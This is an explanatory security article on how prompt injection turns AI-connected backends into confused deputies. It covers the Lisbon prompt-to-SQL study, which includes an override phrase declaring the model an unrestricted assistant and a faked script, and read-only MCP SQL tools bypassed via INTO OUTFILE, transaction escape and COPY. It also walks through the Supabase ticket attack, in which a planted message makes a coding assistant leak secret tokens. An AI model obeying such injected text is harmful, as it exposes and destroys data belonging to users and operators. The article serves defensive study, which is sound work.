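# False assumptions that leave AI-connected backends exposed

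## How text typed by a stranger can reach a database, a file or a command line

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. It cannot look up an order, open a file or start a program by itself, so developers write applications that pass its output to a database, a file store, an internal service or a command line and return the result to the model. An AI-connected backend consists of the servers, databases, files and internal services that a model can act on in this way. A shop's chatbot that looks up parcels has one, and so does a coding assistant that edits files.

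Such systems are now common. In July 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools and data, counted close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software kits. The security problem is that the text controlling the database may come from someone who has no right to access it. Using text to make a model follow an attacker's instructions is called prompt injection. In August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, published a new list of the top ten risks in such applications. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), even though recorded incidents remain fairly few.

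### The path of a harmless question

A shop manager might type "What were today's sales?" into a chat window. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023) traces what happens to such a question in applications that use LangChain, a software library that connects an application to a model.

LangChain first builds the prompt, the full text sent to the model, by filling the empty slots in a template. The 2023 template contained instructions to act as an expert in the PostgreSQL database, query only the columns needed, and use the database's date function if a question involved "today". One slot holds the schema, the list of tables and columns, which LangChain reads from the live database. Another holds the maximum number of rows to return. The manager's question goes into the last slot, at the end of the prompt, exactly as typed.

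The template also sets out a script with four fields: question, query, result, answer. The model continues the script by filling in the second field. It does so in SQL, the language in which programs address most databases, and for the manager it might produce this:

`SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders WHERE order_date = CURRENT_DATE;`

LangChain makes the model stop there, since otherwise it would invent a result and answer from that. The library then extracts the query from the model's reply and runs it over the application's database connection. It appends the returned figure to the same prompt and calls the model again. Only the answer field is still empty, and the model fills it with a sentence the manager can read.

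The application, not the manager, connects to the database. It logs in with its own credentials, and the database runs whatever that account is allowed to run. In the test application of Pedro and colleagues, the account could reach every table and run every kind of SQL statement. Nothing between the model's reply and the database checked whether the person asking was allowed to have the answer.

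Newer applications mostly replace the script with tool calls. A tool call is a structured request by a model to run a function with values the model has chosen. The developer describes each function's name, purpose and input format in advance. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The application sends the model the question and the list of tools, and the model replies with the name of a tool and the values for it. The application runs the function and sends back the output and the conversation so far. This repeats until the model replies with an answer instead of another request. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same process.

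How much this protects the shop depends on the tool. A function `sales_total` that accepts one date lets the model choose only that date. A function `run_query` that accepts any SQL lets the model write the whole query, which puts the shop in the same position as the 2023 template did. LangChain's current SQL tutorial builds the second kind of tool. Its agent (a model that takes a series of actions towards a goal) lists the tables, reads the schemas of the relevant ones and writes a query. After a model checks the query for common mistakes, the agent runs it, corrects any errors the database reports and answers. The check is for faulty SQL, so a valid query that steals data can pass it. LangChain warns of "inherent risks", advises developers to keep database permissions as narrow as possible, and labels its sample tools unfit for production.

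The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard that saves each application from needing its own connectors. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026). An MCP server is the program that offers the tools, and any application that follows the standard can list them and call them. A call is a short message with a tool name and some values; the example in the July 2026 release notes runs a search for "otters". The MCP specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that a model can find and invoke them automatically. It requires servers to validate all inputs and control access, and it recommends that a person be able to refuse a call, but each server's developer has to implement these safeguards. They matter because the protocol works through "arbitrary data access and code execution paths", as an earlier version of the specification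 puts it (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

### Whose words, and whose permissions

A sink is the component where input takes effect. For the sales question, the sink is the database engine; for other tools, it may be a file writer, a URL fetcher or a command line. A trust boundary is the point where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one, and where the system should check them. The manager's question crosses one trust boundary when it enters the prompt, and the model's query crosses another on its way to the database.

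Suppose the shop now puts the same chat window on its public website. A stranger can ask, in ordinary English, for the customer list. This is direct prompt injection, because the attacker types to the model. The narrower term is prompt-to-SQL injection, because the model writes a harmful SQL query that the application then runs. Pedro and colleagues got this to work without writing any SQL themselves.

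The stranger can also reach the model without using the chat window. He could place an order and write an instruction to the model in the delivery note, which is saved in the database. When the manager later asks about recent orders, the query returns the note, and the application adds it to the prompt with the other results. If the application lets the model make further tool calls, the instruction can lead to one. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker's text reaches the model through a page, file or record during an innocent user's request.

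In both versions the application is a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate powers for someone who lacks them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, gives an invented but realistic example. A company lets an agent approve purchases and gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to make the agent change contracts and approve payments. The audit log attributes these actions to a trusted agent, so the company detects the attack late.

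The damage depends largely on what the deputy is allowed to do. Least privilege is the rule that each component gets only the permissions its task needs. Answering the sales question requires reading two columns of one table, and an account with only that permission could not list the customers or delete anything, whatever query the model wrote. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs security patches has write access to the whole file system, which breaks the rule. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs, even though the insider is not in the IT group that has the right to do so.

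The network can increase the damage. The server that runs the shop's chatbot is probably on the company's internal network. In a flat network, most machines can reach most others without further checks, so a chatbot tool that fetches web addresses could also fetch pages from the payroll system. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an attacker who gets into a support-ticket agent and then moves to the billing and refund agents, because little separates them.

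### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Much of this will be familiar to web developers from SQL injection, which is almost thirty years old. In its classic form, a website inserts what a visitor typed, such as a surname in a search box, directly into the text of a query. If the visitor types characters that end the surname and begin a new command, the database runs the command. Parameterised queries prevent this. The developer writes the query with a placeholder for the surname, and the program sends the surname separately. The database takes the query's structure only from what the developer wrote, so it treats whatever fills the placeholder as a value, even if it looks like SQL.

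In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned against expecting a similar cure for prompt injection. He argues that in a database engine, instructions are things the engine does and data are things it stores or uses, so a developer can keep the two apart. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. It receives the developer's rules, the user's question and the customer's delivery note as one sequence, with no inherent distinction between them.

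*Agentic AI and Security* (2025), by an engineer at Liberis, describes a conversation with a model as one growing document, to which each tool result adds more text. The application can label a result "for information only", but the label is just more text in the document, and the model isn't guaranteed to follow it.

David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides an instruction to approve him in his CV, so the model takes part of his data as a command. Researchers are trying to detect such instructions, to train models to rank the developer's instructions above anything in the data, and to mark for the model which parts are data. David C objects that all three impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks there is a good chance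 that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. He presents this as a judgement about current models, not a proof. Whether or not he is right, developers have no such fix today.

Instead, he recommends limiting the harm with ordinary, deterministic code around the model. One rule he finds attractively simple is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The rule came out of an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. In the shop, once the model has read a customer's delivery note, it may do only what that customer may do, even though the manager asked the question. The rule is strict enough that many useful assistants would break it.

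Parameterised queries still work when the developer writes the query, as in `sales_total`, where a placeholder holds the date the model supplies. They don't help in `run_query`, because the model writes the query's structure as well as its values, so there is no fixed query to put a placeholder in.

### Old flaws at the end of a new route

If the model cannot keep instructions and data apart, we need to look at where its output goes. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) examined how a model changes eight well-known kinds of web vulnerability. They conclude that the model usually creates no new low-level flaw. Instead, it turns an attacker's ordinary sentences into a query, a web address, a document or a set of tool values, which a conventional component then processes as trusted input. The table lists the eight classes.

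| Class | Sink | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Database engine | The attacker reads, changes or deletes records |
| Cross-site scripting | A user's browser, if the page displays model output as live code | The attacker's script runs in that user's session |
| Server-side template injection | Template engine, which assembles text on the server | Code runs on the server |
| Command injection | A tool that builds operating-system commands | Commands run with the tool's privileges |
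| Insecure direct object reference | A lookup by record number that skips the ownership check | Other people's records leak |
| Cross-site request forgery | The address through which an assistant saves its memory | False "memories" steer later answers and actions |
| XML external entity injection | A parser for XML, a structured document format | Local files leak, or the server contacts internal services |
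| Server-side request forgery | URL fetcher | The attacker reaches services that only the server can reach |

The evidence for the rows is uneven. For the first five, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian cited earlier studies or public reports of working attacks. They constructed the last three by analogy and tested only one of those, server-side request forgery, on a purpose-built application called TicketOracle. Request forgery against an assistant's memory is also an exception to the pattern because it can begin without any prompt injection. A malicious web page makes the victim's logged-in browser save a false entry to the memory, and the model reads it later, perhaps in an unrelated session.

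In the simplest case, shown in the fifth row, a public chatbot took order numbers from customers' messages and passed them to a lookup function. The function never checked whether the person asking owned the order, and the numbers followed a predictable format. An outsider collected other customers' email and delivery addresses by asking for the contact details on one order after another. A web page that called the same function would have leaked the same data. An ownership check in the function would have prevented both leaks, whether or not the model was "tricked".

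*Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, a survey by Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), treats models as intermediaries that spread and amplify older web flaws. It matches nine of OWASP's ten risks to entries in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* includes examples of model output that goes straight into a system shell or a database.

David C calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous, but his argument concerns a different trust boundary. He is writing about text going into the model, where instructions and data cannot be reliably separated. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian are mostly concerned with the model's output, where the application can still check a query, file path or address with ordinary code before acting on it. They rank such checks above any instruction to the model, because the checks do not depend on the model's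 compliance.

Whether a developer builds them depends on what he or she believes about the system. Seven beliefs would each make a check seem unnecessary:

- A query that the model has written can run as it stands.
- Text that already sits in the application's own database is harmless.
- The values in a tool call are safe to use, because the developer defined the tool.
- An endpoint (an address at which a service accepts requests) is protected if nobody outside knows about it.
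- A request from inside the network comes from someone entitled to make it.
- Outsiders cannot reach a service that listens only on the loopback address, which a machine uses to talk to itself.
- The model will refuse a harmful instruction, or a filter will catch it.

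## Running the SQL that a model writes: the prompt-to-SQL study

An application that runs a model's SQL without review relies on the model to write only queries that the user is allowed to make. Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, the Lisbon researchers who described LangChain's template in 2023, went on to test how far developers can rely on this in *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*. They attacked a chatbot they had built and then five applications by other developers. They presented the work at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) in 2025.

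### What an outsider could do with a chat window

Pedro and colleagues first looked for the most popular frameworks, the ready-made libraries that connect a model to a database. They shortlisted five on the code-sharing site GitHub and kept two, LangChain, which had 80,000 stars (a rough measure of popularity), and LlamaIndex, which had 29,600. They dropped Flowise and Langflow because both leave the SQL to one of these two, and Griptape because it had few users. The SQL-writing parts of LangChain and LlamaIndex were much alike, and the attacks worked on both.

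The study's threat model assumes an attacker with little more than a web browser. He can type to the chatbot and fill in the site's ordinary forms, which save text to the database. He has not seen the source code and does not know the table names. He wants to read other people's records, or to add, change or delete data. The target was a mock job marketplace with one table of users and one of job postings. Its chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and a database account with unrestricted permissions.

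An attacker who doesn't know the table names can easily get them from the model, because the schema is already in the prompt and neither framework had any safeguard to stop the model from repeating it. The attacker can ask which tables and columns exist, decide which query he wants, and reword his request until the model writes it.

With LangChain's template unchanged, the attacker did not need to reword his requests. Pedro and colleagues ran each attack 20 times, and every time the model wrote the requested query and LangChain ran it, whether it deleted the users table, altered someone's record or listed everyone's contact details. The query for contact details named all five columns that the researchers describe in that table. LangChain's template already included an instruction never to query for all columns, so the model was breaking a written rule even before anyone added one about security.

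The researchers then added security rules to the template, including one that forbade any statement that changes the database. A blunt request to ignore the instructions and delete the users table failed, but a more elaborate one succeeded in every run. *Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account for practitioners, explains how the attack worked. The attacker's message told the model that it was now a database assistant without restrictions. It then imitated the template's own script of question, query, result and answer, with the fields filled in as if the deletion had already happened, and repeated the request. Models tend to continue patterns they find in their prompts, and this one copied the deletion into the real query field, which LangChain then ran.

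Another rule limited results to the records of the person asking, and LangChain inserted that person's user number into the prompt. The attacker claimed in the chat to be user 2, and the model wrote a query for user 2's email address. The application had the correct user number from the login, but it passed that number to the model as text alongside the attacker's contradictory claim.

Two further attacks came through the job postings. In the first, the attacker saved a posting with an instruction to report that there were no jobs. This worked in every run against LangChain's simpler chatbot, which runs one query per question, and in 60% of runs against the agent, which can run several. In the agent's other runs, it left the poisoned posting out or listed it with the others. The second attack needed an agent. When another user asked about jobs, the stored text made the agent replace a victim's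 email address with the attacker's, then run an ordinary query so the answer looked normal. The attacker could then reset the victim's password and take over the account. This attack worked in all 20 runs.

Pedro and colleagues repeated the attacks on six other models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. Of the seven models tested in all, five were reliable enough to run both kinds of chatbot, and every attack worked on all five, although one worked imperfectly on PaLM 2 and Llama 2. With those two models, the agent changed the victim's email address but then mentioned the change in its answer or kept repeating the change without ever answering. Neither model had detected an attack, so the researchers attributed this behavior to trouble with complicated instructions.

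All seven models date from 2023, so the success rates don't show how often a current model would write these queries. The application's part in the attacks is less dated, because LangChain ran the queries the model wrote and would have done the same for a better model.

### Five published applications

A test site built by researchers may be easier to attack than real software, so Pedro and colleagues searched GitHub for programs that use the frameworks to query databases and chose five of the more popular ones. For ethical reasons, they attacked copies on their own machines. They hired two security analysts, who first practised on the job marketplace and then each had up to three hours per application.

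The table shows results for three attacks: a direct request to change data, stored text that falsifies an answer, and stored text that makes an agent change data. "Both" means that the analysts succeeded and so did an automated attacker that the researchers trained.

| Application | Model | Direct change to data | False answer from stored text | Change to data from stored text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
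| Dataherald | GPT-4 | Ruled out by design | Analysts only | Ruled out by design |
| streamlit_agent-sql_db | GPT-3.5 | Both | Both | Neither |
| streamlit_agent-sql_db | GPT-4 | Both | Analysts only | Analysts only |
| streamlit_agent-mrkl | GPT-3.5 | Both | Both | Both |
| streamlit_agent-mrkl | GPT-4 | Analysts only | Analysts only | Analysts only |
| qabot | GPT-3.5 | Both | Both | Both |
| qabot | GPT-4 | Analysts only | Analysts only | Analysts only |
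| Na2SQL | GPT-3.5 | Both | Analysts only | Ruled out by design |
| Na2SQL | GPT-4 | Both | Analysts only | Ruled out by design |

The researchers succeeded in 22 of the 23 combinations of attack and application that the applications' designs did not rule out. In the one failure, the application sometimes crashed for unrelated reasons, but the attack also failed when it did not crash. The researchers could not test whether posing as another user would bypass access rules, because none of the five applications had such rules in its prompt.

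Only two design decisions blocked an attack outright. Dataherald's code rejects any query that would change the database, and neither attack on its data got past this check. Na2SQL runs exactly one query per question, so if that query returns a poisoned record, the model cannot run a second one to carry out the record's instructions. The limit did not stop direct requests, since one query is enough to delete a table. Neither decision prevented false answers, because an attacker needs only a permitted read to cause them. Some applications also truncated long query results, which made it harder to plant instructions in the database but did not prevent it.

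The automated attacker began with 361 prompts that the analysts had written against the job marketplace, of which only 75 had worked. Pedro and colleagues kept those and the better failures, had a model reword each prompt several times, and used the result to train Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. With up to 40 attempts at each combination, the trained model succeeded in 9 of 11 combinations with GPT-3.5 and 2 of 12 with GPT-4, or 11 of 23 overall.

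A better model made the attack harder to automate, but the human analysts still succeeded in all twelve combinations with GPT-4. In their article for practitioners, Pedro and colleagues call GPT-4's resistance "incidental rather than a dependable mitigation".

### Why "never delete" is not a permission

A database permission is an entry in the database's records that allows a particular account to perform a particular action. When a statement arrives, the engine checks which account sent it and what it would do, and refuses to run it if there is no matching entry. Neither the wording of the original request nor the reason given for it affects this check.

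The sentence "never delete anything" in a prompt is part of the model's input, and it only makes some outputs less likely. If the model writes a deletion anyway, nothing checks the query against that sentence. LangChain sends the text in the query field to the database through an account that has permission to delete. The attacker's message is also part of the model's input, so he can add as many instructions to the contrary as he likes.

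Longer and cleverer rules may help somewhat. Pedro and colleagues concede that they tested fairly simple rules, and that a prompt with examples of malicious requests might resist attacks better. But they know of no way to write a prompt that is provably secure against every input.

Parameterised queries do not solve this problem, because the model writes the query's structure. Older tools for detecting SQL injection look for a value that has broken out of its slot in a query, but a query written by a model has no slots. Pedro and colleagues considered such tools and set them aside for this reason. The generated query is well-formed SQL that the developer might have written. A query that lists all customers' email addresses may be for a newsletter or for theft, depending on who asked for it, and the SQL does not record who asked.

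Their first recommendation is therefore that developers should, where possible, offer the model parameterised queries or fixed functions instead of letting it write SQL. Where people need to ask questions that no developer has foreseen, something outside the model has to limit what its query can do.

### One limit, enforced in two places

Suppose that user 5 has logged in, and that he has talked the model into writing this query:

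`SELECT email FROM users;`

It returns every email address in the table. LangShield, a set of extensions to LangChain by Pedro and colleagues, intercepts the query and rewrites it before the database receives it:

```sql
SELECT email FROM (
  SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5
) AS users_alias;
```

The inner query returns only user 5's row, so the outer query can give him only his own address. The application's code supplies the number 5, so nobody can change it by typing in the chat. If user 5 is an attacker who persuades the model that he is user 2, the model writes a query for user 2's row, but the rewritten query searches only user 5's row and finds nothing.

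To do this, LangShield needs a list of the sensitive tables and the condition to apply to each. It also needs a parser, a program that works out a query's structure, that can recognise every way SQL can reach a table. This is difficult because PostgreSQL, for instance, has functions that accept a query as text and run it. A parser that searches for table names would treat that query as ordinary text and miss the tables it names.

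The database can enforce the same limit itself. A role in PostgreSQL is an account, or a named set of permissions that several accounts share. Row-level security is a set of database rules that decide which rows each account may read or change. Together they might look like this:

```sql
CREATE ROLE chat_user_5 LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT (user_id, email) ON users TO chat_user_5;
ALTER TABLE users ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
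CREATE POLICY own_row ON users FOR SELECT
  USING (current_user = 'chat_user_' || user_id);
```

The first two lines create an account for user 5's chats and let it read two columns of the users table. The rest limit each account to the row whose number matches the one in the account's name. The application then connects as `chat_user_5` and runs the model's query unchanged, with no need to parse it first. The query that returned every address now returns one. A query for phone numbers fails, and so does a deletion, because the account has no permission for either.

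An account for each user is awkward on a site with a million customers, and the application can no longer share a pool of open database connections among them. A common shortcut is to use one chatbot account and store the current user's number in a session setting, which the policy then reads. This works well when a developer writes the queries, but it is unsafe when a model writes them, because PostgreSQL lets any account change such a setting, even from inside a SELECT. An attacker would only have to get the model to change the number first. For the same reason, the application should log in as the restricted account from the start. If it logs in as a powerful account and then switches to the restricted one, the query can switch back.

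Pedro and colleagues proposed a simpler use of roles in 2023. The application keeps two database connections open, a read-only one for the chatbot and one with full permissions for everything else. This blocked all the attacks that changed data and added almost no time, since the database checks permissions anyway. They cautioned that permissions apply to whole tables, so a chatbot with access to the users table could still read everyone's row. That is a fair criticism of the set-up they tested, though PostgreSQL's column permissions and row-level security can restrict access more finely. The ICSE version of LangShield leaves roles out because a developer has to set them up in the database, and the researchers wanted defences that a framework could supply. They still advise giving the model the fewest privileges it needs.

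### Filtering, rewriting and preloading

Besides rewriting, LangShield offers a filter, a way of loading data in advance, and a guard model that inspects query results for hidden instructions. The filter uses an allow-list, which permits only the kinds of statement it names, such as SELECT, and rejects all others. In the ICSE tests, the filter took 0.7 milliseconds on average and stopped every attack meant to change data. It doesn't stop a SELECT that reads the wrong person's records, and a chatbot that is supposed to update records needs a more complicated filter.

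Rewriting covers the reads that the filter misses. It took 1.87 milliseconds on average, which nobody will notice when the model takes seconds to reply. The main drawback is upkeep, because a new table with personal data has no protection if the developer forgets to list it.

Preloading means fetching the user's own data before the conversation starts and placing it in the prompt, so that the model can answer many questions without a query. In the 2023 tests, fetching the data took 0.7 milliseconds with the database next to the application server. But the longer prompt makes every call to the model slower and more expensive, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text. Preloading therefore suits a customer's address and recent orders better than a catalogue of 200,000 books. Pedro and colleagues count it as a defence against reading other people's data. In their description, though,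 the model still queries the database if it judges the preloaded data insufficient. An attacker would try to cause that, so the protection is reliable only if the developer also removes the model's ability to query the database.

All three methods did well against the attacks the researchers already had. Several published vulnerabilities provide a harder test, in which an attacker knows there is a filter and looks for SQL that its developer did not think of.

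### "Read-only" tools that could write

Pedro and colleagues acknowledge that public reports of a customer's database being destroyed in this way remain rare. They cite three CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known software vulnerabilities, as evidence that the danger is practical. One of these, CVE-2024-36189, appears to be a mistake. It is a cross-site scripting flaw in Adobe's web publishing software, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2024-4706 · Adobe · Experience Manager* (2024). They probably meant CVE-2023-36189, which GitLab's *CVE-2023-36189* (2023) describes as an SQL injection flaw in the LangChain component they studied.

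OSV's *CVE-2023-36189* (2023) lists the flaw as present in LangChain before version 0.0.247. A companion record, GitLab's *CVE-2023-32785* (2023), gives the same version for a flaw that let prompt injection run arbitrary code against the SQL service. Pedro and colleagues ran their ICSE tests on a later version, 0.1.0, and their attacks still worked, so upgrading alone does not solve the problem.

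CVE-2024-8309 concerns a different LangChain component, which writes queries for graph databases, where records are nodes joined by relationships. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-8309 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, an attacker could use prompt injection to create, change or delete nodes and relationships without authorisation. GitLab's *CVE-2024-8309* (2024) adds that an attacker could access the data of other customers who share the same database. In its own *CVE-2024-8309*, the software company Red Hat nevertheless rates the impact as low, because the component's documentation already required developers to restrict the database account and because an attacker needs an exposed address that accepts input from users. The database account is the right place for the control, but the first reason assumes that developers have read and followed the documentation,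 and any public chatbot meets the second condition.

These LangChain components were not advertised as read-only. Neuron, a PHP framework for building agents, did include a tool intended for safe reading, `MySQLSelectTool`. It checked that a query began with a permitted word such as SELECT and contained no blocklisted words. These checks were not enough because a SELECT in MySQL can write a file, as GitLab's *CVE-2025-67509* (2025) explains.

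MySQL's `INTO OUTFILE` clause exists so that people can export data. A SELECT normally returns its rows to the program that sent the query, but with this clause MySQL saves them to a file on the database server instead. Those rows can contain text written in the query itself rather than values from a table, so whoever controls the query also controls what the file contains.

An attacker could turn this into remote code execution, the ability to run commands of his choice on someone else's machine. He first gets the agent to pass such a query to the tool, for example by prompt injection through a public chat. The query begins with SELECT and contains no forbidden word, so the tool approves it. MySQL then writes a small PHP program into a folder that the web server serves pages from. When the attacker opens the program's page in his browser, the web server runs the program.

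The last steps work only if the database account has MySQL's FILE privilege and the server's configuration allows it to write to a useful folder. A tool for reading tables doesn't need that privilege, and removing it would have stopped the attack even with the faulty check in place. GitLab lists the severity as 8.2 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2025-67509 Detail* lists version 2.8.12 as the one with the fix.

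Neuron judged queries by their words. Anthropic's reference MCP server for PostgreSQL instead relied on the database to enforce read-only mode, and it also failed. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) traces the fault. A transaction is a group of statements that a database treats as one unit, and PostgreSQL refuses any change to the data inside a transaction opened as read-only. The server opened a read-only transaction, ran the model's query and then closed the transaction.

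The software that sent the query to the database accepted several statements at once, separated by semicolons. The model's SQL could therefore begin by closing the transaction, and any statements after that ran outside it, with all the account's privileges. The transaction had already ended when the server tried to close it. In Datadog's demonstration, a user claiming to be preparing a migration asks a chatbot to run such a query "as is", and the SQL deletes every table in the database.

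Datadog's engineers reported the flaw in April 2025 and supplied a patch. They later learned that another researcher had reported it in November 2024, eight days after the server's first release. Anthropic corrected the source code in May 2025 and archived the project as not ready for production. The package that people install still had no fix in August 2025, when developers were downloading it about 21,000 times a week.

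The patch sends the model's text as a prepared statement, the mechanism behind parameterised queries, but with no parameters, so the model still writes the whole query. The patch works because PostgreSQL allows only one command per prepared statement, so the text can no longer close the transaction and then run another command.

Others have repeated both mistakes since. ProxySQL, a program that sits between applications and MySQL databases, had a tool named `run_sql_readonly`. Sawicki reports in *CVE-2026-48774* that the tool compared the full text of a query with a weak blocklist, then sent it unchanged over a connection that allowed several statements. An attacker could put a harmful statement after a harmless one. According to Draxlr's *MCP Servers for SQL*, in 2026 the researcher Maximilian Hildebrand found ways to bypass the read-only mode of 14 SQL servers for MCP, and some of these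 bypasses led to remote code execution on PostgreSQL.

A proper parser helps, but only with the cases its developer anticipated. Postgres MCP Pro parses each query and, in its restricted mode, checks the names of the functions that the query calls. VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function* reports that the tool did not check functions in the FROM clause, where a function's output takes the place of a table. A query could therefore call a function that reads files on the server. Forkast commented that developers treat such application checks as database boundaries, and that the trust model collapses "at the first parser gap".

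AWS announced two flaws of this kind in its own PostgreSQL server for MCP in September 2026. In AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), an incomplete blocklist let queries change data in read-only mode. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), published five days later, is more serious. PostgreSQL's COPY statement can start a program on the database server and pass data to it. An attacker could place a crafted COPY statement in content that the MCP server would process during a legitimate user's session. The statement got past the default read-only mode and ran operating-system commands. The attack worked only on databases that customers ran themselves, and only if the MCP server's database account was a superuser or had PostgreSQL's permission to run programs.

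Version 1.1.7 fixes both flaws. AWS still calls a dedicated role with minimal privileges "the strongest control", because the database then enforces the limit whatever SQL it receives. For reading, AWS recommends an account that can only connect and read the necessary schemas (in PostgreSQL, named groups of tables), and whose transactions are read-only by default. A query can switch off that default, so the protection comes mainly from the permissions the account lacks. AWS also warns against connecting as a superuser, because superusers bypass row-level security. In the example of user 5, the policy on the users table would then have no effect, and the query for every email address would return them all.

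Datadog found a vulnerability in the reference server that remains even when the database account is well restricted. The server kept its database connections open and reused them for later requests, possibly from other people. A query that had escaped its transaction could change the connection's settings, which ordinary accounts are allowed to do. Datadog set the time limit for queries to one millisecond, and any longer query on that connection failed, whoever had sent it, until the server recycled the connection. Table permissions can't prevent this, so the patch also discards the connection after every call.

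## Treating stored data as safe: the Supabase support-ticket attack

The poisoned job posting in the Lisbon study reached the agent from the application's own database. Developers tend to trust such text because it passed the application's checks when the form was saved. But those checks don't protect the model. A parameterised query stops a support ticket from changing the SQL that saves it. Escaping, which converts special characters so that a browser displays them as text, stops the ticket from running as a script on a web page. Neither changes the ticket's English sentences, which a model may follow as instructions.

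A related belief is that an assistant can safely hold full rights over a database if only staff use it. In July 2025 General Analysis, a company that works on safeguards for AI agents, showed how an attacker could exploit both beliefs together in a mock support system on Supabase, a service that hosts PostgreSQL databases for app developers. A customer's ticket caused a developer's coding assistant to copy a table of secret tokens to a place where the customer could read it.

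This attack was a demonstration, and nobody is known to have stolen real data from Supabase's users this way. Supabase wrote in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025) that no leak of a customer's data through MCP had been reported.

### From a ticket to a table of secrets

The mock system had a table for tickets, one for their messages, and a private table named `integration_tokens` that held keys to other services. Willison quotes General Analysis's account of the attack in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. Pomerium, which sells access gateways, identifies the database role used at each step in *When AI Has Root*.

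1. The customer files a ticket through the public support form. The form uses a role named `anon`, which may create the customer's own ticket and messages and do little else. He stays within that permission, but he addresses his message to the coding assistant. It tells the assistant to read `integration_tokens` and add the contents to the ticket as a new message.
2. A support agent may read the ticket and reply to it. Her role has no rights to sensitive tables, so at this stage the message is just an odd piece of text.
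3. A developer asks the assistant in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest tickets. She is entitled to see them. Cursor fetches them through Supabase's MCP server, which connects as `service_role`, a role with full access to the project's data.
4. The customer's message is now in the model's prompt. The model follows it and requests every row of `integration_tokens`. The database returns them, because `service_role` may read that table.
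5. The model inserts the tokens into the ticket as a new message, which `service_role` may also do.
6. The customer reloads his ticket. He is allowed to read the messages in it, and one of them now contains the tokens.

The attacker could then delete the message, according to Tansive's *Runtime Defense Against Prompt Injection in Supabase MCP*, by the developer of an open-source tool for controlling agents.

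Pomerium points out that the attack violated no database permission. The customer was allowed to write to his ticket and read it, and the assistant had permission for every step in between. The assistant was a confused deputy, using the developer's rights to carry out the customer's request.

### Why correct rules for customers protected nothing

The customer could not have read the tokens table himself. PostgreSQL first checks whether a role has a grant, which is permission to use the table, and only then applies row-level security policies to filter the rows.

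The policies that apply to a request depend on its role, which on Supabase depends on the key sent with it. Supabase's *API keys* describes two main kinds of key. A publishable key sits in the code of a website or mobile app, where anyone can find it. Requests with that key run as `anon`, or as `authenticated` if the user has signed in, and developers write their policies for these two roles. A secret key belongs on the developer's own servers, and requests with it run as `service_role`. That role has the BYPASSRLS attribute, which makes PostgreSQL skip the policies. The assistant's query for the tokens ran as `service_role`, so the developer's rules for customers did not apply, however carefully they were written.

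Such a role is useful for nightly backups and invoicing programs, which need every row. Supabase tells developers to reserve secret keys for components they control, such as servers and back-office tools that make their own authorisation checks. An invoicing program selects its rows with code that a developer wrote in advance, whereas the coding assistant chose its queries based on everything in its prompt, including a stranger's message. The assistant also had no authorisation check of its own to replace the one PostgreSQL skipped.

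To prevent leaks, Supabase tells developers to keep secret keys out of web pages, emails, URLs and logs, and it rejects a secret key sent from a browser. In the demonstration the key never leaked. The attack worked because the customer's text reached a program that was already using the privileged role. Supabase also notes that a key distinguishes between applications, not between users. The database could therefore identify the privileged program behind a query, but not whether the developer or the customer had prompted it. Any service account with more rights than its task needs has this weakness once outsiders can influence the program that uses it.

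General Analysis wrote that the assistant's access "bypasses all row-level security (RLS) protections". Supabase called this a misconception, because the policies "remain fully enforced" and the server had operated at a higher privilege. The two descriptions are compatible, since exempting certain roles is part of how PostgreSQL enforces its policies. Supabase's version makes it clearer that a developer should change the assistant's database role, since adding more policies for customers would not have prevented the attack.

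For the task in the demonstration, a sufficient role might look like this:

```sql
CREATE ROLE ticket_assistant LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON support_tickets, support_messages TO ticket_assistant;
CREATE POLICY assistant_read ON support_tickets
  FOR SELECT TO ticket_assistant USING (true);
CREATE POLICY assistant_read ON support_messages
  FOR SELECT TO ticket_assistant USING (true);
```

The grant lets the assistant read the two tables that hold tickets and messages. The policies let it see every row in them, since row-level security would otherwise return no rows. If the model then followed the instructions in the customer's message, PostgreSQL would reject both the query for the tokens and the attempt to add a new message.

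The role should not own the tables either. PostgreSQL normally exempts a table's owner from row-level security, unless the owner chooses to be subject to it. A coding assistant that creates tables can easily end up owning them.

### The lethal trifecta

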